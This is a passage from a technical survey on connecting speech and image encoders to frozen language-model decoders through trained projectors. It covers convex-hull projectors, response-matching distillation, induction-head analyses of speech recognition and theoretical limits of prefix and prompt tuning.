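None of these projectors restricts where its output can land. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNVLM*, designed one that does, by building every projected vector from the decoder's own vocabulary:

p = softmax(LN(W₂ LN(W₁f)))

v = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

LN is a normalising step that keeps the numbers on a steady scale. The softmax turns its input into positive weights that sum to one, with a weight pᵢ for each entry in the vocabulary. That entry's token embedding is eᵢ. If the weights were 0.7 for "apple" and 0.3 for "red", the projected vector would lie on the line between those two embeddings, closer to "apple". For any image, the projected vector stays inside the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the region they enclose.

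Masry and colleagues compared a weighted-average projector with other projectors on nine tests of reading scanned documents, using a 3-billion-parameter decoder. The weighted average scored 58.8, a small multilayer network 53.1 and an attention-based projector 50.7. When they added strong random noise to the encoder's features, the multilayer network's score fell by 25.5 points and the weighted average's by 1.7.

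However, they trained the decoder along with the projector, so the comparison doesn't establish that a frozen decoder would benefit as much. The convex hull argument also has a gap. In ordinary text, the decoder receives only the embeddings themselves. Restricting the input to their convex hull keeps it near those embeddings, but the hull also contains points that ordinary text never produces, such as a half-and-half mixture of "cat" and "tax".

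It can also lose detail. In a test of partly hidden words, the system read the place name "Llanengan" as "Llanongan" and "Gorden" as "Garden". Masry and colleagues suggest that the projector favours common tokens. These two errors were hand-picked, so they show the kind of mistake to look for but not how often it happens. The design also adds computation, because the projector has to weigh about 128,000 vocabulary entries for every image patch, and W₂ alone has nearly 400 million weights.

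*LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reduces that overhead by using only 19,200 common tokens. Its projector scored about the same as a multilayer network on general questions about images, so the large advantage on documents didn't carry over. The paper describes the projector's weights as probabilities, but its formula has no softmax. Without one, the weights could be negative or sum to more than one, and the projected vector could leave the convex hull.

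Ye and colleagues give a reason to doubt that projected vectors should be trained to be close to token embeddings. They added a training term that pulls the decoder's average internal state for a recording towards the state for its transcript and away from those for other transcripts. The question-answering score was 23.3 without the term, 21.7 with it applied to the input embeddings, and 30.7 with it applied halfway up the decoder's layers. If this holds more widely, it matters more that projected vectors produce the right processing inside the decoder than that they resemble token embeddings.

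### Why transcripts and captions make poor targets

Transcripts are an obvious training target for a speech projector because large collections of transcribed recordings already exist. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *BLSP*, with a frozen decoder based on Llama 2. The system transcribed well, with a word error rate of 3.7% on clean recordings, but scored 0.0 on every other task they gave it, including translation, identifying a speaker's intent and judging sentiment. The decoder's internal state just before it answered was almost the same whatever the instruction.

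The decoder could still do all of those things with written input. The projector had learned to produce vectors that encoded the words and also worked as a command to transcribe them, much as a soft prompt would. Varying the wording of the transcription instruction during training didn't help, because the correct response was always the transcript.

Document compression has the same problem. Pilchen and colleagues trained an encoder to compress passages so that the decoder could reproduce them. With one vector for every sixteen tokens, the decoder reproduced short passages almost perfectly. But when they asked it questions about a passage, it tended to repeat the whole text. They fixed this by alternating reproduction with a task in which the decoder had to continue a partly compressed text.

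Training on captions limits the decoder less than training on transcripts. Frozen, which learned only from captions, could still answer some questions about pictures. Captioning involves selecting what to describe, whereas transcription is the same fixed operation on every input. In both cases, training teaches the projector one way of responding and does not ensure that the decoder's other abilities remain available.

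### Response matching

BLSP replaced the transcript with the decoder's own answer to it. If projected vectors carry the same content as a transcript, the decoder should respond to both in the same way, so its response to the transcript can serve as the target for the recording. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a recording and its transcript from an ordinary speech-recognition dataset.
2. Give the frozen decoder the transcript, with an instruction to continue the text in fewer than 40 words, and save the continuation.
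3. Give the decoder the same instruction again, this time with the recording's projected vectors in place of the transcript's token embeddings.
4. Measure how probable the decoder now makes the saved continuation, and update the projector to make it more probable.

Wang and colleagues repeated this for 8.8 million recordings. The decoder supplied all the answers, so nobody had to write any. The researchers had already fine-tuned the decoder on 52,000 written instructions, and they kept both it and the encoder (from Whisper-small) frozen.

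They chose continuation because it is close to what a language model does anyway and produces varied text, so the projector can't get by with one fixed kind of response. The system then followed instructions it had never received with speech. On general questions about 1,460 recordings, ChatGPT judged 88.5% of its answers acceptable, compared with 94.5% when the decoder read the correct transcripts and none for the projector trained on transcripts. (The 2024 BLSP-KD paper used the same questions but dropped ChatGPT as the judge, having found its verdicts unreliable for comparing similar systems. The gap between 88.5% and zero is too large for that to matter.)

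Training on continuations preserved exact wording less well than training on transcripts. The word error rate on clean recordings was 10.4%, nearly three times as high. A continuation depends more on the gist of a passage than on each word, so this training put little pressure on the projector to preserve every word. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with an instruction to repeat the words lowered the error rate to 6.4% and improved most other results, so transcripts are useful as a small part of the mixture.

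### Matching probabilities instead of one answer

A saved continuation records only one of the many answers the decoder might have given. BLSP-KD instead compares the decoder's probabilities for every possible next token. Write x for the transcript, s for the recording's projected vectors, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the saved response. The loss is

L = −Σⱼ Σ_w p(w | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) log p(w | s, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

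The outer sum runs over positions in the response, and the inner sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The decoder produces the first probability when given the transcript and the second when given the projected vectors.

Wang and colleagues call this the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but their formula equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the transcript-based probabilities. The projector can't affect that entropy, so minimising either gives the same result.

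Suppose only three words could come next, and compare two projectors:

| Next word | From the transcript | From speech, projector A | From speech, projector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| snow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| fog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The saved response would contain "rain", the most probable word. Ordinary cross-entropy looks only at that word, giving a loss of −log 0.60 = 0.51 for A and −log 0.90 = 0.11 for B. It therefore prefers B, even though A reproduces the decoder's behaviour on text exactly. The KL divergence is zero for A. For B it is

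0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) ≈ −0.24 + 0.54 + 0.07 ≈ 0.36

so B's overconfidence now counts against it. (The formula as printed gives 0.90 for A and 1.26 for B, which differ by the same 0.36.)

Overconfidence of this kind appears to happen in practice. Kang and Roy trained an audio encoder for a frozen 3-billion-weight decoder and measured perplexity on the saved responses, which is lower when the decoder finds them more probable. Perplexity was 1.608 when the decoder received the correct transcripts, but 1.531 when it received speech through an encoder trained only on the saved tokens. The decoder therefore gave the text version's answers a higher probability from speech than from text. When they also trained the encoder to match probabilities and internal states, perplexity was 1.604, almost the same as for text, and the system's summaries improved.

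In BLSP-KD, replacing the saved answer with the full probabilities, with the same projector and data, raised translation from 20.1 to 21.5 BLEU. Answers to general questions also overlapped more with the decoder's answers to the transcript (46.1 against 42.4 on the same scale). A conventional cascade, in which a speech recogniser gives the language model a transcript, scored higher still, at 24.3 BLEU, when it used the complete Whisper model. However, Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, and the BLSP-KD projector on about 3,000. A cascade whose recogniser was trained on the same 3,000 hours scored 20.9, below the 22.0 of the best BLSP-KD version that trained only the projector.

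Freezing also keeps the target stable. If LoRA changed the decoder for both text and speech, the two sets of probabilities could move closer only because the answers to text had changed. When Wang and colleagues tried LoRA, they applied it only at the speech positions. It added 0.2 and 0.5 BLEU on the two translation tests but slightly worsened the answers to general questions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

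Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization of Speech Large Language Models with Multi-Task Behavior Imitation*, extended response matching to several tasks. Their frozen decoder, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, continued each transcript, rewrote it and picked out its nouns or verbs. They trained the projector so that the decoder would give the same responses to speech. They also trained on ordinary transcription and on some inputs that were part text and part speech.

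Their hardest test used 1,100 school mathematics problems read aloud by a speech synthesiser, a kind of task that none of the training covered:

| System | Spoken mathematics, % correct | Word error rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder reading the correct text | 36.5 | – |
| Cascade with Whisper | 21.4 | – |
| Response matching on several tasks | 20.1 | 3.97 |
| Projector trained on transcripts only | 0.0 | 1.97 |
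| Projector trained on human-labelled answers for several tasks | 0.0 | 3.12 |

Training on labelled answers for several different tasks still didn't produce a system that could attempt a new task. Response matching performed nearly as well as the cascade but far below the level reached on the written problems, and one misheard number can spoil a calculation. Response matching also had twice the word error rate of training on transcripts alone. Variety in the training tasks helped in its own right. The system followed 46% of differently worded transcription requests after training on continuation alone, 60% after training on the three tasks together, and 85% with the full recipe.

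The 2026 system of Gopal and colleagues came closer to the performance of text input. They trained it on 5,870 hours of transcribed speech to match the decoder's final internal state instead of its output probabilities, with an extra term to keep the projected vectors near the transcript's token embeddings. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 5. On spoken questions about a written passage, in five languages, the system averaged 3.96, compared with 4.14 for written questions and 3.99 for a cascade. On open-ended instructions in English, it scored 4.41, compared with 4.52 for text and 4.08 for the cascade. In Chinese, it scored 3.33, below the cascade's 3.95. All the test questions were synthetic speech, which is cleaner than most real recordings.

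Systems that train the decoder have not eliminated the gap either. *X-OPD* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared speech models with their text counterparts on three benchmarks. Spoken input lowered the average score by 9.6% for GPT-4o's audio version, 10.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 11.3% for Qwen3-Omni.

Cao and colleagues tried to repair Qwen3-Omni by freezing the audio encoder and projector and training the decoder, the reverse of the arrangement here. Training on answers saved from the text model widened the gap to 19.6%. When the speech model wrote its own answers and the text model scored each token, the gap narrowed to 3.4%. They explain that a model trained on another model's answers gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. With a frozen decoder the damage may well be smaller, since the saved answers come from the same weights that later produce the speech answers. But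 the saved answers still start from a perfect transcript, so having the text model score the speech model's own answers might also be worth trying when training a projector.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose two people say "That's great", one sincerely and the other sarcastically. The transcripts are identical, so response matching gives both recordings the same target. If the projected vectors differ in a way that changes the decoder's answer, the loss goes up for at least one recording. Training therefore pushes the encoder side to remove the influence of tone, as well as that of the speaker's age, hesitation and background street noise.

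Kang and Roy acknowledge that their method prevents the decoder from using anything in speech beyond the words. This limit comes from the training target, not from freezing the decoder. A frozen decoder can respond to sarcasm if its input indicates sarcasm. To train the encoder side to provide that information, a builder can change the text that produces the target, for example to "That's great (said sarcastically)". Sincere and sarcastic recordings of the same words then have different targets, so training favors keeping the tone. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier system, DeSTA2.5-Audio, that takes its targets from the language model's responses to written descriptions of the audio. Systems trained this way can learn only the qualities that the descriptions mention. FreezeEmpath, which the section on steering covers, is another attempt to get emotion into a frozen decoder.

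This is even harder for images, because no text is fully equivalent to a picture. Response matching suits speech when only the words matter, and compressed documents, where the original text is a perfect reference. For a photograph or a sensor record, someone has to decide what the equivalent text should contain, and anything it leaves out becomes noise in training.

### One encoder for several decoders

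A projector works only with the decoder it was trained with, because each language model has its own embedding size and its own arrangement of directions in the embedding space. Much of the encoder's work is the same for every decoder, so ARC-Encoder shares one large encoder, built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, across decoders and gives each decoder its own small projector.

That projector reduces 3,072 numbers to 2,048 and then expands them to 4,096. It has about 15 million weights, less than 1% as many as the encoder. Each decoder also gets its own trained marker vectors, which indicate whether to reproduce the compressed text or continue from it. At every training step, the program picks one of the frozen decoders at random and updates the shared encoder and that decoder's projector. Pilchen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The shared encoder worked better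 with Llama, probably because both came from the same model family.

A builder may also want to train with a small decoder and switch to a large one afterwards. At each training step, a decoder with half a billion parameters needs roughly 1/28 as much computation as one with 14 billion. An ordinary projector can't be reused after the switch because its output is the wrong size for the new decoder. LangBridge solves this with a projector that outputs 19,200 weights for tokens shared by the Llama and Qwen vocabularies. The system then applies those weights to the new decoder's embeddings for the same tokens.

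Liao and colleagues trained this projector with Qwen2-0.5B, then moved it to Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model with this projector scored 63.8 on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, compared with 63.7 for a conventional projector trained with the large model from the start. On MMBench, a broader test, it scored 76.2, compared with 78.2 for the conventional projector. Moving from Qwen to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked about as well.

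But after each move, they followed LLaVA's recipe and also trained the language model, so the large decoder could adapt to the transferred projector. They also didn't test a projector without the first stage of training, so it isn't clear how much the stand-in contributed. If the decoder has to stay frozen, it is safer to keep the encoder from the small model and train at least a new projector with the large one, as Tsai and colleagues did when they moved their prompt-writing model to a new embedder.

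## What fixed weights can and cannot be made to do by their input

A projector with a few million trained weights can get a text model to transcribe speech, even though the model was never trained on sound. The model must already contain mechanisms that work on both projected vectors and words. A builder who keeps the weights frozen can use only these mechanisms, so it helps to know what they do and how far an input can redirect them.

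### How a text model copies from a recording

Attention in each layer runs as several heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Some of them, known as induction heads, continue a repeated sequence by copying. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and, some lines later, "Marie" again:

1. In an early layer, another head adds to each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "Curie" now carries a trace of "Marie".
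2. In a later layer, the second "Marie" produces a query that matches this trace, and the induction head attends to "Curie".
3. The head's output raises the score of "Curie" as the next token.

Language models develop induction heads while training on text. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, showed that speech recognition through a frozen decoder depends on these heads. SLAM-ASR trains only a projector between a frozen speech encoder and a frozen language model, which serves as the decoder. In their version, the decoder receives one projected vector for every tenth of a second of speech, a request to transcribe, and the words it has written so far. If the vectors for each spoken word roughly stand in for that word, the recording acts as a rough first copy of the transcript, and the decoder can transcribe it by repeating the sequence.

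To find the induction heads, they gave each decoder 50 random tokens twice over, and ranked the heads by how strongly the second copy of a token attended to whatever had followed the first. This test used no speech at all. They then stopped the ten highest-ranked heads from attending to the projected vectors, left everything else running, and measured the word error rate:

| Decoder | Nothing blocked, % | Ten induction heads blocked, % | Ten random heads blocked, % |
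|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The ranges cover three training runs, and the random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads. Ten heads are about 5% of Gemma's total, compared with 1.5% of Llama's and 1.2% of Ministral's, which probably explains some of Gemma's collapse. The damage to Ministral was slight, and Llama still got most words right, so other heads must also contribute to recognition. Induction heads were a minority (33% to 40%) of the heads that mattered most to recognition, though only 4% to 9% would be expected by chance.

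The same experiments showed that switching off one part of a network can make that part look far more important than it is. Blocking one head in Llama's layer 8 raised the word error rate to between 45% and 56%, but blocking it together with a neighbour in the same layer raised the rate only to between 3.8% and 7.2%. The two heads use the same keys and values but write their results in nearly opposite directions, so the effects of their attention to irrelevant parts of the recording cancel out. Blocking only the first head leaves the second's output uncancelled, which is why the error rate rises so much.

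Fedorchenko and Alumäe suggest that this is why such a small projector is enough, since its vectors only have to be good enough for the decoder's existing matching circuits to work on them. The evidence supports this explanation well for transcription. Answering a question about a picture involves more than copying, and nobody has traced that process in a frozen decoder in as much detail.

### How far other inputs come to resemble text

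For the copying to work, a key computed from a projected vector must match a query computed from a word. Yet Lee and colleagues found that image and text vectors were almost at right angles to each other at GLM-5.2's input. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) fed images, video and audio through trained projectors into frozen models of up to 7 billion weights and compared the resulting vectors with text vectors after every layer.

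Text vectors and the vectors projected from other inputs never merged. Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to a running total, the residual stream. In that stream, the average vectors of the two kinds had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Vicuna, a 7-billion-weight model. The projected vectors were also longer and changed much less from one layer to the next. Inside the layers, after normalisation has evened out the lengths and attention has mixed the positions, the similarity reached about 0.45. It also rose as the projector trained, although the training objective had no term for it. Shukor and Cord call this implicit multimodal alignment and attribute it mostly to the architecture, in which each layer makes a small correction to its input.

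They also asked whether images and text use the same weights. For each dataset, they selected the most important weights, scoring each by its size and the strength of the signal that reaches it. The selections for image questions and written captions overlapped by 0.65, where 1 would mean identical selections. This is weaker evidence of sharing than the figure suggests, because a large weight scores well whatever the input is, and even random selections would overlap by 0.54 at the lighter of the two cuts they tried, which keeps 70% of the weights. A swap test gives stronger evidence. When they deleted the weights that mattered least for one kind of input and ran a different kind through the rest, performance fell only a little.

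Models with closer internal alignment scored better on image benchmarks and described fewer objects that were not in the picture. Shukor and Cord conclude that poor alignment is a main cause of such errors. But they compared checkpoints from one training run and a few variants of one model, and longer training could improve both alignment and accuracy without one causing the other.

Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, found a similar overlap at the level of whole layers. They measured how much each block of layers changes the decoder's internal vector, since a block that changes it little may be unnecessary. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern was nearly the same for speech and text. Using text alone to choose which layers to cut from the speech system had the same effect as using speech. After removing 28.6% of the layers, retraining the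 projector and repairing one layer with LoRA, they got a word error rate of 2.36% on clean recordings, up from 2.01%.

However, they measured at the last position in the sequence, which holds a text token rather than a projected vector. The result shows that the model processes the words after a recording in the ordinary way, but it shows less about the recording's own vectors, which may well evolve more slowly, as Shukor and Cord describe.

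### What a prefix can do to one attention head

So the frozen layers can process foreign vectors. How much those vectors can change the way the layers process the rest of the input is a separate question, which has an exact answer for a single attention head.

Take one head at one position. For each content position j that it can attend to, let wⱼ be the exponential of the match between the query and that position's key. The head divides by the total W = Σⱼ wⱼ to get attention weights aⱼ = wⱼ/W. Its output is the weighted average o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value at position j. Now put one trained vector in front of the content, with exponentiated match u and value vₚ. The total becomes W + u, and the prefix receives a share

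α = u/(W + u)

of the attention. Every other weight becomes wⱼ/(W + u), which equals (1 − α)aⱼ. The new output is

o′ = (1 − α)o + αvₚ

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this result and confirms it in the first layer of a LLaMA model. Suppose the head gives 0.7 of its attention to one word and 0.3 to another, and the prefix takes α = 0.4. The two words then get 0.42 and 0.18, which is still a ratio of 7 to 3, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio.

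The output can still change a great deal. If the two words have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the old output is (0.7, 0.3). Adding a prefix with the value (0, 2) changes it to (0.42, 0.98), making the second number the larger one. But the prefix pushes the output towards (0, 2) whatever the words are, and the words affect only the strength of the push, through α. Fine-tuning the query and key matrices changes the wⱼ themselves and could change their ratio from 7:3 to 1:9.

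A longer prefix can push the attention output towards several values, and the mix can in principle depend on the content. Petrov and colleagues found that attention within trained prefixes hardly varied from one input to another, so most of that flexibility went unused.

In one experiment on very small transformers, a model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix achieved 0%. The head had learned to attend to small digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

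A second model had learned four tasks (sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each and adding two to each), with nothing in the input to indicate which to perform. A prefix could select any of the four with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix even combined two of them, sorting the numbers and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it scored 1% on a new task, replacing each number with a count of how often that number occurred. LoRA learned this counting task in a four-layer model with 92% accuracy, while a prefix of twelve vectors with exactly as many trained parameters scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters.

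Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills a model already has but cannot teach it a new one. In a toy model the distinction is clear, because the experimenters know everything the model has learned. A large language model has been trained on so many tasks that if prompting fails on one, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the skill or the search for a prompt was poor.

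### Why the limit loosens with depth

The derivation holds the content's own vectors fixed. That is true in the first layer, but every later layer receives content that the prefix has already altered. Leave out everything between two attention layers for simplicity. Before the exponential, the match between positions i and j in the second layer becomes

αᵢαⱼc + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ)f(i) + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ)g(j) + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ)mᵢⱼ

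where mᵢⱼ is the match without the prefix and c is a constant. The term f(i) depends on the content of the position that attends, and g(j) on the content of the position that it attends to. Because g(j) differs between positions, the ratio of 7 to 3 no longer has to hold. If g happened to be large for digits and small for letters, for example, digits would gain attention throughout the text.

The prefix still can't add a new rule about pairs of positions. To count repeated numbers, each position must find the others with the same content. This requires a relation between i and j, which only mᵢⱼ contains. This limit is consistent with the failure on the counting task. Real models also have a nonlinear network between consecutive attention layers, and over dozens of layers the effects compound in ways the formula doesn't cover.

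Measurements on larger models confirm that the first-layer result doesn't extend upwards. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trained prefixes for two language models of 3 and 7 billion weights. In the last layer, the attention among the ordinary tokens looked clearly different with the prefix and without it, even after they removed the prefix's own share and rescaled the rest. They show this for just one example from each of two datasets. They also compared internal vectors at layer 18 of the smaller model, using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same structure. LoRA left the score at 0.998. Prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors brought it down to 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. (The score compares the layer's outputs, not the attention pattern itself.)

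So a prefix can disturb a deep model much more than LoRA does, yet it learned tasks less well in Wang and colleagues' tests. They attribute this to a trade-off visible in the formula for one head: the prefix overwhelms the content if α is large and has little effect if α is small. α also shrinks as the content gets longer. In the example above, α = 0.4 means that u is two thirds of W. If longer content made W ten times as large, the same prefix would get only about 6% of the attention.

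The analysis by Petrov and colleagues covers vectors placed before the content. A soft prompt placed after the content can attend to it, so from the second layer on, the prompt's vectors differ from input to input. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes the prompt more expressive. The same effect may partly explain why SLQ, the image search method of Lou and colleagues, did better with its trained vectors at the end.

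### "Some transformer exists" and "this pretrained model"

Several theorems appear to contradict all of this. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that prompts can make one fixed transformer approximate, to any accuracy chosen in advance, every function whose output changes no faster than a set rate as its input changes.

The theorem states that there exists a transformer such that, for every function, there exists a suitable prompt. The order matters because the proof constructs the transformer for this purpose. The theorem therefore does not establish whether such a prompt exists for a given pretrained model and a given function.

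In the construction, the prompt selects which function the fixed network computes. If every number is rounded down to one of the ten values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, and inputs and outputs each consist of two such numbers, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs. That makes 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible tables that assign an output to every input. The prompt is a 200-digit serial number that identifies one table, and the network's weights encode a procedure for finding that table and looking up the row for the given input. Nothing about training on text favors learning such a procedure.

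A later construction needs only one attention head to approximate functions of one input vector. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi built a prefix in which each vector holds a sample input and the function's value at that input. The head compares the real input with all the samples and averages the stored values, giving the nearest samples most of the weight. This agrees with the formula for one head, because the constructed weights stop the content from attending to itself, so α is 1 and the old output vanishes. The new output is a mixture of the prefix's values, and with enough of them it can approximate any continuous function.

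This construction may need a very long prefix. For inputs of m + 1 numbers, with m at least 8, the bound on the number of prefix vectors grows as the error to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10¹¹³. Petrov and colleagues note that a tighter bound may exist. They also say that the weights in the construction are unlikely to arise in real training, and that nobody knows which functions a real pretrained model can approximate through its prefix. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that another published construction, at the scale of a small language model, would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise just two question-and-answer pairs.

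These theorems refute the argument that a transformer's behaviour must be limited because its weights are fixed. Whether a particular model is limited depends on what its weights contain. There is a little direct evidence that real models also respond to inputs that aren't words. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they replaced the token with a single vector that didn't have to match any token's embedding, and searched over its values, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without exhausting the possibilities.

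### Predicting coins

These claims are hard to test on language models because nobody can compute the ideal answer. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used coin flips, for which the ideal prediction can be computed. They trained small networks to predict sequences of 100 flips, each from a new coin whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), and the trained networks come close to it.

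They then asked whether a prompt could turn the trained network into an ideal predictor for one particular coin, which lands heads 20% of the time. That predictor should always answer 0.2. A prompt of six ordinary flips gives too little evidence to hold the estimate steady. If one of the six is heads, the estimate is 2/8 = 0.25, and one further head moves it to 3/9 = 0.33. A thousand flips with 200 heads would work in principle. With a soft prompt of only six trained vectors, the transformer matched the ideal predictor over the 50 flips for which they had tuned the prompt, and stayed close to it up to 200 flips.

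In the second task, each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. An ideal predictor uses the early flips to infer which coin produced the sequence. After six heads in ten flips, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, and the right forecast for heads is 0.76. The original network would predict 7/12, or 0.58, since it still allows for every coin in between. No prompt of six or 25 vectors made the network match the ideal predictor. LoRA and full fine-tuning both did so for the transformer.

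The theory explains the difference. For a network that treats its input as evidence about a coin of unknown bias, more evidence narrows the estimate around a single value. No sequence of flips could rule out every value except 0.2 and 0.8. Strictly, this argument covers only prompts made of real flips. Trained vectors differ from every input used to train the network, so they could have overcome this limit, but in these experiments they improved the predictions without doing so.

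Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. It came fairly close to the ideal on the two-coin task, though its performance deteriorated quickly after 50 flips. A soft prompt can therefore exploit computations that training did not create. This complicates safety arguments, because a list of what a model learned may omit things its inputs can make it do.

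### How much a prompt can hold, and what it can reach

The universality theorems concern transformers built for the purpose, but Meyer and colleagues used a counting argument to prove limits that hold for any transformer. A small enough change in a prompt makes no noticeable difference to the output, so only a finite number of prompts have distinguishable effects. Suppose each prompt vector can take a million values with distinguishable effects on the decoder. Ten vectors then give 10⁶⁰ different prompts. Twenty questions with 10,000 possible answers each have 10⁸⁰ possible lists of answers, so the prompts can produce at most one list in 10²⁰.

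The number of arbitrary answers a prompt can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. Arbitrary answers are those the decoder cannot work out, such as the telephone numbers of a company's staff. Answers that follow a pattern the model knows take up hardly any room, which is why "translate into French" works for millions of sentences.

Meyer and colleagues' second theorem limits how much prompts of any length can store, and they present it as the first formal proof that transformers degrade on long inputs. But the limit is enormous. It grows roughly as (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is the number of values in each vector, r is the maximum length of a vector, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. With d = 768, as in a small model from 2018, and Lr as low as 10, the limit is around 10⁹⁹⁹ answers. Real models degrade on long documents well before reaching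 it, so something else must be the cause.

The limits are much tighter for a transformer with only one layer. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under some technical conditions, there are two questions for which no prompt, however long, will make such a model answer both correctly. This is because, as with a single head, the prompt pushes the outputs for both questions towards the same points.

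Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied an idea from control theory to full-sized language models. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested which tokens a short prompt could make the most probable continuation, which they called the reachable set. With prompts of at most ten ordinary tokens, the token that actually came next was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 most probable candidates were reachable at least 85% of the time. Some prompts made the least likely token the most likely one. Reaching one chosen token is much easier than controlling a paragraph. But if projected vectors can be chosen freely, they can reach everything text can and possibly more, because they can match the token embeddings of any text prompt.

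### When the encoder does the computing

Most of these limits concern a constant prompt, meaning one shared by all inputs of a task. Wang and colleagues assume such a prompt in their theorems, and the coin and sorting experiments used one too. An encoder and projector produce new vectors for every input, which changes what the decoder has to contribute.

A constant prompt P to a frozen decoder g has to satisfy g(P, x) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the task, so the decoder must do whatever work depends on x. With an encoder, each x gets its own vectors P(x), and the system only has to satisfy g(P(x)) = f(x). The encoder can work out the answer itself and send vectors that make the decoder write it down. This works whenever such vectors exist and the encoder can compute them. Limits on what a constant prompt can make the decoder do are therefore not limits on the whole system. This is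 an inference from how the theorems define a prompt, which they don't prove themselves.

No prefix could get the toy models to do the counting task, but an encoder trained on the lists of numbers could do the counting and pass on vectors that stand for the results. A decoder with induction heads would only need to copy them, as it copies from a recording. The toy models might still fail, because nothing in their training required plain copying. Zolkepli's work on speech recognisers supports the idea that the encoder can do the new work. Training the encoder side with the decoder frozen still achieved nearly all of the improvement on new languages, although those decoders had already learned to transcribe.

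An encoder only partly removes the limits of a constant prompt in the usual arrangement, where it receives the picture and the decoder receives the question as text. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its vectors for a given picture are the same whatever the question, and so act as a constant prompt. In the terms of Meyer and colleagues, the number of unrelated details about a picture that the decoder can report grows at most in proportion to the number of projected vectors. Any reasoning that depends on the question has to happen in the decoder, with its existing attention patterns. Giving the encoder the question as well can avoid these limits.

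The encoder also normally runs only once, before the decoder writes anything, so it can't respond to what the decoder produces. In the two-coin task, an encoder given the flips so far could compute the right forecast and pass it to the decoder, but the system would have to rerun the encoder after every flip.

Tests of the decoder alone can't establish what the finished system is unable to do. If a text model can't identify a chemical from its spectrum with any prompt, the same model may still name it correctly when given a trained encoder's output, because the encoder has identified the chemical and the decoder only supplies the name. The larger the encoder and the more task-specific its training data, the more the assessment has to focus on the encoder.

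## Steering the finished system and predicting its behaviour

After training, an operator can change what the system does without altering the decoder's weights. The easiest way is to reword the written instruction. Some upstream models have a state that a person can edit, such as a star rating or a detected emotion, and the projector passes the edit on to the decoder. The operator can also replace the encoder, though this requires a new projector. Most of the evidence that the output follows these changes comes from inputs that resemble the training data. On unfamiliar recordings, a system in which only the projector was trained can do far worse than a conventional speech recogniser.

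### Rewording the instruction

The decoder may follow a new instruction about a recording less readily than one about a document, even though it receives both instructions as ordinary text. In BLSP, a projector trained only on transcripts made the decoder transcribe regardless of the instruction. Rios, Sourabh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding with SLAM-ASR*, found a milder version of the same problem. They connected a frozen Whisper encoder to a frozen multilingual decoder of about 3 billion weights, and trained a separate linear projector on transcription for each of 11 languages.

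They then asked the system whether each recording mentioned a person by name, yes or no. On average, it gave a short answer of the right form 49.8% of the time, and otherwise it transcribed the recording instead. The rate was 93.5% for English and 0.2% for Tamil. Transcription accuracy didn't predict this rate. French and Hindi had almost the same character error rate (15.3%), but the system gave an answer of the right form 79.3% of the time in French and 3.6% in Hindi. They trained each projector only once, so some of the variation between languages may be due to chance.

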